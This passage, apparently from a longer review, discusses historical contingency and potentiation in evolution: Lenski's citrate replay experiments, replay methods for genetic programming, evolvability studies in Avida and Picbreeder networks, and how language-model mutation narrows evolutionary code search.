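Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, traced the ability to use citrate through the frozen samples. They found no citrate users at generation 31,000. Citrate users made up about 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500 and 19% at 32,500, then fell to about 1% at 33,000. The early users grew very poorly on citrate, and others in the population were probably outcompeting them for glucose. An improved version of the trait then spread, and the population grew several times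 larger. No other population had evolved the trait when Blount, Lenski and Losos reviewed the evidence in 2018, after more than 65,000 generations.

A trait that evolves so late and in only one population might require an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population. Alternatively, an earlier change in this population might have made the trait possible, or at least more likely. If the mutation were simply rare, bacteria from every point in the population's past would evolve the trait equally rarely. If an earlier change had helped, bacteria from after that change would evolve it more often than those from before it.

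Blount and colleagues revived bacteria from up to 14 points in the population's past, including the original ancestor, and ran three experiments with them. In one, the cultures evolved under the original conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, the researchers spread large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited to see whether any would grow.

| Replay experiment | Replays | Replays that produced citrate users | Generation from which the successful bacteria came |
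|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two) |
| Citrate plates, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 (four); 32,500 |
| Citrate plates with more cells, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 (two); 27,000 (two); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two) |

None of the 852 replays that began with the ancestor or with bacteria from the first 15,000 generations produced citrate users, compared with 17 of the 2,360 that began later. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers randomly reassigned the successes among the replays a million times and compared the average starting generation of the successful replays with the real average. In the experiment under original conditions, the real average was generation 31,750, while shuffling gave about 24,900. A difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The largest experiment gave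 the weakest evidence, with an 8% probability of a chance result, mainly because a single clone from generation 20,000 produced two of its eight successes. For the three experiments combined, the probability was below 0.01%.

The earlier change did not simply make the bacteria mutate more, since an unrelated mutation occurred at almost the same rate in the ancestor and in the clones that had produced citrate users. The researchers estimated that those clones mutated to citrate use at a rate of about 7 in 10 trillion per cell per generation, several hundred times lower than the typical rate for a single DNA letter. They found no such mutation among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, which puts the ancestor's rate below about 4 in 10 trillion. The population's history therefore raised the rate by a factor of at least about two, and possibly much more, since the experiment can't give an upper limit.

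Later work identified some of the genetics. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* divides the trait's evolution into potentiation (which made it attainable), actualization (when it first appeared) and refinement (which made it useful). In actualization, an accidental duplication of a piece of DNA put a silent gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a switch that works in the presence of oxygen. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* adds that the benefit of this duplication depended partly on an earlier improvement in the use of acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. An earlier change can thus make the decisive mutation more frequent or more useful.

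Other microbiologists have disputed this interpretation, arguing that selecting directly for growth on citrate should produce such mutants fairly easily, and that the long wait reflects the conditions of Lenski's experiment more than any special history. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the trait depended on the population keeping its adaptive potential until competition subsided. The replays compare ancestors and descendants under particular conditions, so they support a claim about potentiation only under those conditions. A stronger method of selection might make the ancestor's history irrelevant.

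The other eleven populations come close to meeting the definition of lock-in. A population descended from the same ancestor grew much larger in the same liquid, but these eleven have not done so in more than 65,000 generations. The evidence that they cannot is still indirect, because the replays used bacteria from the one successful population.

### The five steps of a replay experiment

Computer scientists can borrow this method and apply it more exactly. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, set it out for evolutionary computing in five steps:

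1. Choose an outcome, and a population that reached it.
2. Record the state of that population at several points in its past.
3. Restart evolution many times from each of those points.
4. Measure how each restarted run ends.
5. Compare the results across the points to find out when the odds changed.

The potentiation of a population at a given point is the percentage of replays from that point that reach the outcome. If 40 of 100 replays from generation 39 find a solution, the potentiation there is 40%. This is an estimate with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of successes and n is the number of replays. Here the standard error is about five percentage points, so small changes between neighbouring points may be noise. If the true potentiation is 5%, sets of 100 replays will commonly give estimates from 1% to 9%.

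Replays are most useful for studying rare outcomes. If 50 runs from the same start all find a solution, the start already made success almost certain, and nothing in a particular run's past explains it. If only one of the 50 finds a solution, something in that run's past is probably worth locating. Ferguson and Lalejini distinguish the actualizing event, such as the final mutation that turns a program into a solution, from the potentiating events that made it more likely. A record of the run is often enough to identify the actualizing event, but only replays can measure potentiation.

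Recording is easier in a computer than in a laboratory. In many systems, a run with the same random seed repeats itself exactly, so the experimenter can make many ordinary runs, then repeat only the interesting ones while saving everything. The best record is a complete snapshot of the population, including each program's location if the population has a spatial structure or several islands. Saving a single representative program takes less storage but leaves out its competitors, and replaying from a sample of the population biases the results in consistent ways. Experimenters can also replay from each ancestor along one lineage, as a 2023 study of associative learning in digital organisms did. This is simplest when each program has only one parent.

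Each replay keeps the original settings but gets a new random seed. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend that it also end at the same generation as the original, so a replay of a 1,000-generation run from generation 300 lasts for 700 generations. This suits the question of what a run can still achieve within its budget, but it makes potentiation depend on the time left as well as on the population, so even an unchanged population becomes less likely to succeed as the deadline approaches. The citrate replays under original conditions all had about the same length, so a later starting point didn't leave less time.

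Replaying 100 times from every generation of a 200-generation run takes 20,000 replays. Fewer are needed if one first tests every twentieth generation, finds the interval in which potentiation changed most, and then keeps dividing that interval. The first step takes about 1,000 replays, and five more points are enough to narrow the interval to a single generation, for a total of about 1,500. This method can miss a sharp rise followed by an equally sharp fall between two of the tested points.

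Replays also avoid the weakness of the earlier 45-to-5 comparison, in which runs with different data structures may have differed in other ways too. Replays from one saved population all start from exactly the same state and differ only in what follows. The difference between replays from two points therefore measures the effect of everything that happened between those points. If they are a single generation apart, there are few possible causes.

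### Three solutions in a thousand runs

To demonstrate the method, Ferguson and Lalejini used a genetic-programming system that evolved 500 programs for 200 generations. The task was to label a whole number as small if it was below 1,000, large if it was above 2,000, and neither otherwise. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 training cases it got right. The system chose parents by lexicase selection, which goes through the cases in random order and at each one keeps only the programs that do best on it. Each child was a copy of one parent with random changes to its instructions. A program counted as a solution if it passed all the training cases and another 1,000 cases not used in selection. The researchers designed the system so that solutions would be rare, did not tune it for the task, and kept the runs short so that the replays would take less computation.

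Of 1,000 runs, each from its own random starting programs, 529 ended with a best fitness of exactly 75%. Only three (0.3%) found a solution. Ferguson and Lalejini call the 75% level a local optimum that frequently traps populations, but the three successful runs passed that level. The researchers did not replay or extend any of the 529 runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether those runs were locked in or would have escaped with more time.

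The researchers exactly repeated the three successful runs, which they called Populations A, B and C. They saved the whole population at every generation and started 100 replays from each saved population, up to the generation in which the solution appeared.

| Population | Generation of the solution | Largest rise in potentiation | Best fitness at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | from 1% to 40%, at generation 39 | stayed at 75% |
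| B | 120 | from 5% to 62%, at generation 93 | rose from 75% to 76% |
| C | 172 | at generation 170 | had been at 99% |

Population A is the most instructive case. Its best fitness jumped from 48% to 75% at generation 28, by far the most visible improvement in the run up to that point, but its chance of finding a solution hardly changed. Eleven generations later, that chance rose fortyfold while the best fitness stayed the same. Someone watching only the scores would have mistaken generation 28 for the turning point. By generation 57, practically all replays succeeded, although the population took another 18 generations to find the solution.

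In Population B, potentiation varied between 0% and 13% for most of the first 92 generations, and some of that variation must be sampling error. The rise to 62% at generation 93 is much too large to be sampling error. Fitness rose by only one point at the same time, the equivalent of one more training case, which would have looked negligible next to the earlier jump in fitness from 48% to 75%.

Population C passed the 75% level without any increase in potentiation, and at times its potentiation fell substantially. Some of the decline could have arisen because replays from later generations had fewer generations left. Ferguson and Lalejini present the decline as evidence that evolution can reduce a population's potential. The population stayed at the 99% level until a single event in generation 170 both made a solution likely and produced it.

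In all three cases, fitness was a poor guide to the chance of success. The cases differ in almost every other respect, including when the decisive change came, which was 36 generations before the solution in A, 27 in B and almost at the end in C. Three populations from a single system are not enough to tell which pattern is typical. The sample also contains only runs that succeeded. Some failed runs may have had high potentiation at some point and lost it, and replays of successes can't reveal how often that happens.

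### Finding the cause with engineered replays

Replays show when the odds changed but not why, so Ferguson and Lalejini traced the family trees of the three populations to look for causes. The dominant lineage in Population B had acquired two mutations at the critical generation, one that replaced an instruction and one that inserted a new one. The lineage in Population C had acquired two replacements. The dominant lineage in Population A had not changed, so the population's potential must have risen for some other reason. For example, a promising program might have left unusually many offspring in that generation, making it much less likely to disappear by chance. Ferguson and Lalejini did not test this or any other explanation.

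They propose following up such findings with engineered replays, which start from a state that never existed in the original run or use different settings. For Population B, this would mean making one version of the parent program with only the replacement and another with only the insertion, then running a set of replays from each. If the replacement alone raised potentiation to about 62% and the insertion left it near 5%, the replacement would be the cause and the insertion a hitchhiker. If neither did much alone, the mutations would matter only in combination. This would be epistasis, which *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes as a possible basis for contingency in general.

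Engineered replays can also change other things, such as the population's diversity, the scoring rule or how the system selects parents. An experimenter could measure a founder's effect by removing the founder from a saved population. Ferguson and Lalejini recommend always running ordinary replays alongside the engineered ones as a baseline for comparison.

### What limits the method

Replays require a finished run that contains the outcome of interest. If no run has ever solved a problem, every replay will probably fail as well, and the estimated potentiation will be zero at every point in the run. A hundred replays can all fail even when the true potentiation is as high as about 3%, so they would usually miss the 0.3% chance of success that the genetic-programming runs began with. One could instead replay the failed run with the highest fitness, but Ferguson and Lalejini warn against assuming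 that potential for higher fitness is also potential for a solution.

Replays can't guide a search while it is running. To find out which of two candidates has the better prospects, the system would have to evolve each one to the end many times, which would take longer than finishing the original run. Any forecast made during a run has to rely on a method that needs less computation.

Replaying evolution afterwards takes a lot of computation. The replays of Populations A, B and C amount to about 36,700 restarted runs. If each ran to generation 200, they required about 24 times as many generations as the thousand original runs combined. This was feasible because the programs were tiny. It usually won't be when a language model generates each mutation and each test takes substantial time. Klarna's search with AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. At that pace, 100 replays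 from its midpoint alone would take almost three years if they ran one after another.

It is also unclear how far the findings from one replayed run apply to other runs. An experimenter who identified the event that potentiated Population B would still not know whether making such events more common would help more runs succeed, or whether the same event would help in a different system or on a different problem. Ferguson and Lalejini expect comparisons across many replay experiments to start answering these questions. Such comparisons could also show whether potentiation usually rises gradually or in bursts, how long a population typically takes to make use of it, and how often it falls before the outcome appears.

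## Can two equally good programs have different futures?

In one population that Ferguson and Lalejini replayed, the chance of finding a solution jumped while the best score stayed the same. Two populations with the same best score can therefore have very different prospects. So can two programs with the same score, because their prospects depend on what mutations can turn them into. A program's capacity to produce better descendants is called its evolvability. Researchers have studied it most closely in Avida, where they can evolve two programs many times each and compare their descendants.

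An Avida organism is a self-copying list of instructions, drawn from 26 kinds, that runs on its own simulated processor. Its child goes into a neighboring cell on a grid, often of 3,600 cells, and overwrites whatever was there. An organism's fitness is the speed at which it reproduces, not a score that someone assigns. Organisms usually get extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions, which combine strings of 32 binary digits. The simplest function doubles an organism's speed and the hardest multiplies it by 32. Experimenters measure time in updates, during which each organism executes 30 instructions on average.

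### Every possible ancestor of length eight

Most Avida experiments begin with an ancestor that a researcher wrote by hand. For *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017), C G, LaBar and colleagues instead searched for ancestors by running all 209 billion programs of eight instructions. They found 914 that could copy themselves, about one in 230 million. No program of seven instructions could.

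The 914 replicators fall into two classes that copy themselves differently. About three quarters are in the fg class, named after the letters for two instructions in its copying routine, and the rest are in the hc class. At this length, a program can't change from one class to the other one mutation at a time without ceasing to work along the way.

The researchers founded ten populations from each of the 914 replicators and let them evolve for 20,000 updates, with rewards for all nine logic functions. Nearly all the replicators produced fitter descendants, but the fg programs improved much more. Their genomes grew longer and they acquired logic functions. C G and colleagues report in one place that only fg programs acquired any, and in another that hc programs did not in most populations.

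They attribute the difference to length. Eight instructions are barely enough for copying, so a program needs more room before it can compute anything else. The instructions may also explain why only one class grew much, although the experiment did not test this. An fg program checks what it has just copied before deciding whether to repeat its loop, so the same loop can in principle copy a longer program. An hc program jumps by a number stored in memory, and the right number may change with the program's length. Hang, Torng and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of natural selection on the performance of maximum parsimony*, describe a similar hazard in Avida, where copying can become so finely tuned to one genome length that all other code has to fit within that length.

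However, the two classes were not equally good at the start. The fittest of the 914 were all fg programs, and many of the least fit were hc programs. Faster copiers also go through more generations in 20,000 updates, so part of the fg programs' advantage may come from their higher initial fitness. The experiment shows that the choice of ancestor mattered a great deal, but it does not separate the effect of evolvability from that of initial fitness.

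The researchers then put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one population and let them compete for 50,000 updates. They repeated this 200 times and traced the most common program at the end back to its ancestor. The three replicators that were fittest at the start, all from the fg class, won 131 of the 200 competitions. Most of the other winners came from the same clusters of closely related programs.

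C G and colleagues conclude that chance plays only a minor role when many replicators compete from the beginning. But if replicators appear very rarely, the first one has no rivals, and its copying method determines what can evolve later. The competition also happened to favour the more evolvable class, because it rewarded fast copying and the fastest copiers could also grow. Members of the same group had earlier found a trade-off in evolvability among replicators with a fixed length of 15 instructions, and they point out that in such a world the winner could limit the complexity of everything that follows.

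### A complex function and its simpler parts

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution produces something that no single mutation could create. They chose EQU, the hardest of the nine logic functions. EQU compares two strings of digits and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ. Avida has only one logic instruction, and a program must execute it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

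Fifty populations started from one ancestor that could copy itself but perform no logic functions. When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU within 100,000 updates. Another 50 populations were rewarded only for EQU, and none evolved it, even though they tried more programs, about 21 million on average compared with 12 million in the first group.

The populations that failed show that programs with the same score can differ in potential. When only EQU counts, a program that already performs several simpler functions scores no higher than one that performs none. Selection doesn't preserve the code for the simpler functions, so mutation destroys it. When those functions earn rewards of their own, the code accumulates. In one population the researchers studied in detail, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for the function.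 Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions.

EQU evolved fairly repeatably but by many different routes, and no particular simpler function was essential. The researchers tried 36 environments in which one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, with ten populations in each. At least one population evolved EQU in every environment, and 124 of the 360 did so overall. Counting only generations in which a child differed from its parent, the lineages took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle.

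Some of those histories included mutations that were harmful when they arose. In the population studied in detail, EQU appeared at step 111. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this damaged genome, and one of them produced the child that could perform EQU. When the researchers reversed the step 110 mutation in that child, it lost EQU, so the harmful mutation was part of the solution.

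In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on it. Harmful mutations further back may also have been necessary, because the researchers looked only one step back in each lineage. *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution* (Ferguson, 2024) cites a broader experiment by Covert and colleagues in 2013, which compared ordinary populations with populations in which the system automatically reversed harmful mutations. They found that harmful mutations can make complex traits more likely to evolve.

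Harmful mutations can survive under Avida's selection method, because an organism that runs at half speed still reproduces and chance decides which neighbour a new child overwrites. Large tournaments almost never let a weaker program reproduce, so they would almost entirely prevent programs from reaching EQU through harmful mutations.

The environment can also make populations more evolvable. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) gave no extra reward for harder functions but added parasites, programs that steal processor time from any host that shares a function with them. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without. Hosts had to keep finding new functions to escape, and their genomes became more evolvable in the process. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway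 through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites but more complex than those that had never had any.

### A harmful mutation that made learning likely

Lenski and colleagues could show that EQU depended on an earlier mutation, but not how much that mutation had raised the odds of EQU evolving. Researchers can measure this by replaying evolution from each ancestor, as Ferguson and Ofria (2023) did for a simple form of learning in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*.

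The organisms follow a path. At each point they read a number that tells them whether to go forward, turn left or turn right, and a wrong move puts them in an error state that they have to back out of. The signals for going forward and backing out are always the same, so organisms can inherit the right responses. The signals for left and right are random numbers that differ for each organism. The first turn is always left, so an organism can solve the task by remembering the first unfamiliar number as "left" and treating the other as "right".

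Of 200 populations, 16 ended with organisms that learned reliably. Another 140 evolved a cruder strategy in which the organism always assumes the same direction and corrects itself when that fails. The task is a simplified version of one used by Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), who found that simple reflexes need to evolve first because they provide the building blocks for learning.

Ferguson and Ofria chose four of the lineages that had evolved learning and restarted evolution from their ancestors, running 50 replays from each. They first tested every fiftieth ancestor, then every ancestor in the stretch where potentiation rose most.

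| Lineage | Step with the largest rise | Potentiation of learning | Effect on fitness at the time | Step at which learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | rose to 92% | none | 537 |
| B | 104 | rose from 44% to 80% | beneficial | 195 |
| C | 279 | rose by 64 points | harmful | 305 |
| D | 548 | rose by 50 points | none | 556 |

The harmful mutation in Lineage C produced the largest increase, 26 steps before learning appeared. Until then, the organisms had told the two signals apart by checking which number was smaller. This worked only if the "left" number was the smaller one, so they could learn in about half of all cases. The mutation replaced this check with a test of whether two numbers were equal. At first the organisms could no longer learn at all. The next mutation restored some of the lost fitness, and another at step 285 let the organisms benefit from the new test, raising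 fitness far above its earlier level. The equality test didn't depend on which number was larger, so it could support learning in every case.

With 50 replays per step, the difference between two neighbouring steps has a standard error of at most ten points. A rise of 64 points is too large to be due to chance, although picking the largest jump from a noisy series tends to overstate how large that jump is.

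Lineages A and D provide the most direct evidence that equally good programs can have different futures. In each, a parent and its child had practically the same fitness, but the child's descendants were far more likely to evolve learning. In Lineage D, the child's genome contained a new comparison that was not yet useful. Eight steps later, a mutation elsewhere connected it to the organism's turning behaviour, and the organism could learn.

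A lineage can also lose its potential. At step 432 of Lineage A, potentiation passed 50% for the first time in the tested steps, but by step 480 it had fallen back to 20%. The organisms had been storing the signal for a left turn without using it, and later mutations broke this mechanism. The loss did not reduce their fitness at the time, so selection did not prevent it.

Ferguson and Ofria also counted how many genomes capable of learning lay within two mutations of each ancestor. In Lineage D, the decisive step raised that number from under 800 to more than 100,000. In Lineage A, it rose only from 2 to 9, out of about 56 million, but the learners within reach were thousands of times fitter than before. In Lineage C, both the number and the average fitness of nearby learners fell, while the chance of learning rose by 64 percentage points. Counting nearby improvements would have given the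 wrong answer there, because the benefit depended on a longer series of mutations.

The four lineages are a small and selective sample. All four had succeeded, and the researchers picked short ones because replays take so much computation. In a chapter of his dissertation, Ferguson extended the work to 50 lineages, which took 4,000 runs because only 1.25% of runs evolved learning. Each lineage contained a single step that significantly raised the odds, usually because of one mutation. The chapter had not yet been published when he submitted the dissertation, and it too covers only successes. Still, the larger sample makes it unlikely that sudden rises are peculiar to a few lineages.

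### One image, two networks

Two programs can also differ in evolvability even when they give the same output for every possible input. Neural networks, which compute through layers of simple connected units called neurons, are an unusually clear example.

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A neural network generated each picture by computing the colour of each point from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new set of variations. The evolutionary algorithm behind the site, NEAT, started with small networks and added neurons and connections over the generations. There was no fixed target, so a visitor whose egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots instead. Users found thousands of recognizable images this way, including a skull.

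Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the evolved network that draws the skull with one trained to draw the same picture. They first rewrote the evolved network in a regular layered form that performed the same computation. Then they gave a network with that layout random connection strengths, known as weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting all weights in small steps to reduce the error. The two networks' skulls looked effectively identical.

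Kumar and colleagues then looked inside both networks. Since the only input is a position in the picture, they could draw each neuron's response as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The evolved network had only 24 distinct patterns across all its layers. The trained network had many more, most of which looked little like a skull, and left-right symmetry appeared only in its final layer.

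They also changed one weight at a time and watched the effect on the picture. In the evolved network, many weights controlled something recognizable. One changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture with no meaningful pattern and almost always broke its symmetry. Changing one weight is a typical mutation in a search of this kind, so the test shows which variants would be available to selection. Mutants of the evolved network would include other skulls and faces, while mutants of the trained network would be mostly damaged copies.

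Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores the same information several times in disconnected pieces, such as one for each side of the skull, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. Kumar and colleagues compare it to a program full of copy-pasted code, in which the same rule has to be changed in several places.

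One objection is that the trained network may be just as orderly but look disorganized because the researchers examined individual neurons. A network can spread a clear feature across many neurons, so that only the right combination reveals it. Kumar and colleagues tested this by examining combinations of neurons and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull still broke up, while the evolved network's skull still varied in meaningful ways. These results weaken the objection, although they can't rule out every way of combining neurons.

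The sample is a more serious limitation because the detailed comparison covers only three pictures, all of them notable discoveries. The researchers chose the illustrated weight changes to show each network at its best, but they also published the complete set so others could check whether the examples are representative. They cite Huizinga and colleagues (2018), who found that well-separated features were common in Picbreeder networks, so the evolved skull network is probably not a fluke.

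The two networks also differed in several ways, any of which could account for the disorder. The evolved network grew from a small one, had no fixed target, and passed through many generations of human choices. The trained network started at full size with random weights and a single target. Visitors may also have selected for evolvability without meaning to, since they would have had no reason to continue the line of a network whose offspring were all shapeless.

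Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms, like gradient descent, to produce fractured representations if they pursue one fixed goal. In support they cite, among other work, a 2011 study in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley tried to re-evolve Picbreeder images by aiming directly at them. That study still uses evolution but changes the goal, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of the path than a comparison with gradient descent does.

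It remains unclear whether this applies to large models. Each Picbreeder network has a few inputs and draws one picture, and Kumar and colleagues call it a toy domain. They argue that the picture represents everything the network can do, because it shows the output for every possible input. A language model, they argue, could likewise answer well while storing the same idea in many disconnected pieces. As evidence they cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020, whose ability to add up objects depended on what the objects were. They concede that such signs become subtle or disappear in larger models. They think the disorder may still be there, so good answers alone could not refute the hypothesis. Testing it would require looking inside the models or measuring how easily they learn something new.

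### What the score leaves out

Two programs that do the same thing, and so get the same score, can have entirely different neighbours on the fitness landscape. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* found pairs of 100-instruction Avida genomes that performed the same logic functions but differed at every position. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes a similar distinction about neural networks, which can agree on every observed output and still respond differently to interventions in their internal workings, such as mutation.

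A search could try to measure evolvability directly by making many mutants of a program and testing them, but this takes computation, and the result depends on what is counted. In the study of 100-instruction genomes, a mutation was more likely to produce a new combination of functions in complex organisms, but simple organisms could reach more new combinations in total. Complex organisms would therefore look more evolvable over a few mutations, but less evolvable over very many. Lineage C shows that even a count of useful neighbours can be misleading.

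Evolvability also depends on the scoring rule. Of the 23 mutations that produced EQU in Lenski and colleagues' populations, 20 would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward, because they damaged other functions. Without that reward, selection would not have favoured moving towards EQU, even from the same program with the same neighbours. This matters for any system that selects parents by their current performance, including AI agents that rewrite their own code.

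The child at step 548 of Lineage D was about 50 percentage points more likely than its parent to have descendants that could learn, but this did not help it reproduce. Its line survived by chance or through some other useful mutation, and in another run it could have died out within a few generations.

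## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

Mutations in Avida are random, so a program's possible mutants depend only on the program and the instruction set. A language model proposes changes that resemble its training code and depend on the wording of the prompt. It can rewrite a data layout and every routine that relies on it in one step, which would let a run escape an entrenched feature. But it may also keep writing the same few kinds of program, so that the run explores much less than its number of mutations suggests.

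Language models give early results another way to influence later ones. An Avida organism inherits only its parent's code. In a system such as AlphaEvolve, the prompt contains other programs and their scores as well as the parent, and some systems add notes on earlier attempts, so a program can affect later mutations even if it has no descendants.

### Mutation without selection

When a run settles on one kind of program, it could be because the scores favour that kind or because the model keeps proposing it. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, isolated the model's effect by removing the scores. They asked a model to mutate a program, then to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps, keeping every valid mutation whether or not it improved the program.

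The programs control an agent on a grid and are written in a tiny language with if-statements, loops, four tests (such as whether there is a wall in a given direction), three directions and four actions. Gurkan and colleagues recorded each program twice, once in full and once as a bare structure with a placeholder for every test, direction, action and logical operator. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard on the left, do nothing, otherwise turn right". That structure covers 192 programs, since it has one place for a test, one for a direction and two for actions.

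In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, mutated three starting programs under 50 different wordings of the instruction, producing 150 chains. The researchers compared these with 150 chains that used a standard mutation from genetic programming, which replaces a randomly chosen part of a program with random new code. The random chains visited about 270 different programs and 143 structures each. Of the language-model chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 structures. A chain that visits fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps repeats a structure it has already visited in more than 93% of those steps. Gurkan and colleagues report a median of about 10 structures for the language-model chains, but the individual results they list give a median of 7.

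The number of different programs and structures depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. The table shows the counts for four of the instructions, starting from the smallest and the largest program.

| Instruction | From the smallest program | From the largest program |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 249 programs, 142 structures | 278 programs, 168 structures |
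| "Generate an alternative version of the program with structural changes" | 124 programs, 47 structures | 133 programs, 48 structures |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 41 programs, 10 structures | 119 programs, 4 structures |
| "Produce a slightly changed program based on the original" | 4 programs, 2 structures | 221 programs, 5 structures |

It is hard to predict from an instruction's wording how much exploration it will produce. Asking for "a change to the existing structure" led to only 28 programs from the smallest start, compared with 124 for the similar request in the second row. Only a few of the 50 wordings kept producing new structures until the end. Most chains produced nearly all their variety in the first 50 to 100 steps.

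To check whether luck explained these differences, Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 chains for each of four instructions, all from the medium-sized starting program. Chains told to make exploratory modifications averaged 269 programs and 140 structures, while those asked for "a small mutation" averaged 52 programs and 1.7 structures. Repeats of the same instruction gave similar results, so the wording mattered much more than luck. A single chain can still be far from the average. In the main experiment, the exploratory instruction produced only 162 programs and 86 structures from the same starting program.

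The choice of model mattered as much as the wording. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 converged the most, visiting as few as 6 programs and one structure in 300 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with reasoning turned on, visited up to 301 programs and 225 structures. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also produced more variety with reasoning. Each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, so the extremes are more reliable than the ranking in between. All seven models tested are small or date from 2025. Convergence was worst in the smaller models and those without reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better.

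### Separating the model's influence from the run's history

An attractor is a small set of forms that repeated mutation keeps returning to. Attractors narrow a search, but they don't by themselves make it path-dependent. Suppose chains of mutations start from two programs, X and Y. If chains from both end with structure P, the model sets the outcome, and neither the starting program nor the run's history matters. If chains from X always end with P and chains from Y always end with Q, the starting program sets the outcome. Path dependence within a run requires that chains from the same program sometimes end with P and sometimes with Q, and that an early mutation changes the odds of each.

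Gurkan and colleagues counted the structures in each chain but did not compare structures across chains, so they did not establish which of these cases applies. Still, the starting program seems to have had a lasting effect. They describe the effect of its size as modest, but across the 50 instructions, the median chain from the smallest program visited 37 programs and the median chain from the largest visited 150. Both visited fewer than 10 structures. A longer program has more tests, directions and actions to swap, so the chains that began with long programs probably kept them long. If all chains had drifted towards the same few forms, this difference should have faded.

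The chains with only one structure are even clearer cases. The counts must include the starting program, because the most varied chain visited 301 programs in 300 steps. A chain with only one structure therefore kept the structure it started with. In those chains the model preserved what it was given, which is close to the opposite of returning to the same forms from any start.

Studies of other repeated processes give more support to the idea that the model sets a constraint. Gurkan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, in which models turned text into images and images back into text in 700 separate loops. The images converged on 12 dominant motifs. They also cite *Digital Red Queen* (2026), which evolved programs that fight each other in the game Core War. Populations with very different starting points converged on similar general-purpose strategies,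 though their code did not converge. These populations were under selection, so their similar behaviour may reflect what wins in Core War as much as what the model tends to write.

Attractors in the grid programs were sometimes temporary. One chain soon began to alternate between two complete programs and did so for most of its 300 steps. In other chains, the model stayed among near-identical programs for dozens of steps, then jumped to a very different program and settled there. Without selection, every jump survives. A search that keeps only improvements would reject most of them, so selection might hold a run near its first attractor more firmly than in these chains. It might also push the run out by rewarding rare, unusual mutations. Gurkan and colleagues leave this question open.

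The experiment has other limits. The grid language is so small and unusual that training data includes little of it, whereas models have learned many Python conventions, which could make their Python mutations more varied or more repetitive. The analysis also ignores behaviour, although two programs with the same structure can behave very differently. For example, one may turn towards resources and the other away from them.

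Replays could show whether the model sets the outcome or an early survivor influences it. If the model sets it, replays from any generation will end with the same forms, and swapping the model will change them. If an early survivor matters, replays from after its takeover will differ from replays from before it, even with the same model and instruction.

### What 121 recorded runs contain

In a complete evolutionary search, scores, parent programs and competition affect the results along with the model's tendencies. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 such searches in a dataset called EvoTrace. The searches used four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models, and each ran for 100 iterations. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles, and the other ten came from AtCoder,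 a programming contest site where a judge scores each program. The dataset keeps the code, parent, prompt and score of more than 10,000 programs, so the researchers could trace the best program in each search back to the starting program.

The lineages were short, with a median of 6 steps on the mathematics tasks and 4 on the contest problems, compared with 15 mutations behind AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices. Most programs in a run therefore contributed no code to the final program, although they may have contributed ideas through the prompt.

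Short lineages can arise even if selection did not pick out a few early winners. If a search drew each parent at random from all earlier programs, the expected depth of the program at step k would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. The median run found its best program about three quarters of the way through on the mathematics tasks and about halfway through on the contest problems. The formula gives depths of 4.9 and 4.5 at those points, not far from the observed 6 and 4. All four systems choose parents more carefully than that, but we could not tell this from lineage depth alone.

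Pelleriti and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a jackpot followed by a flat stretch, in which the run produces nothing better. A flat stretch is not necessarily lock-in. The researchers tested one other explanation, that the run had found a good program but not the right numbers for it.

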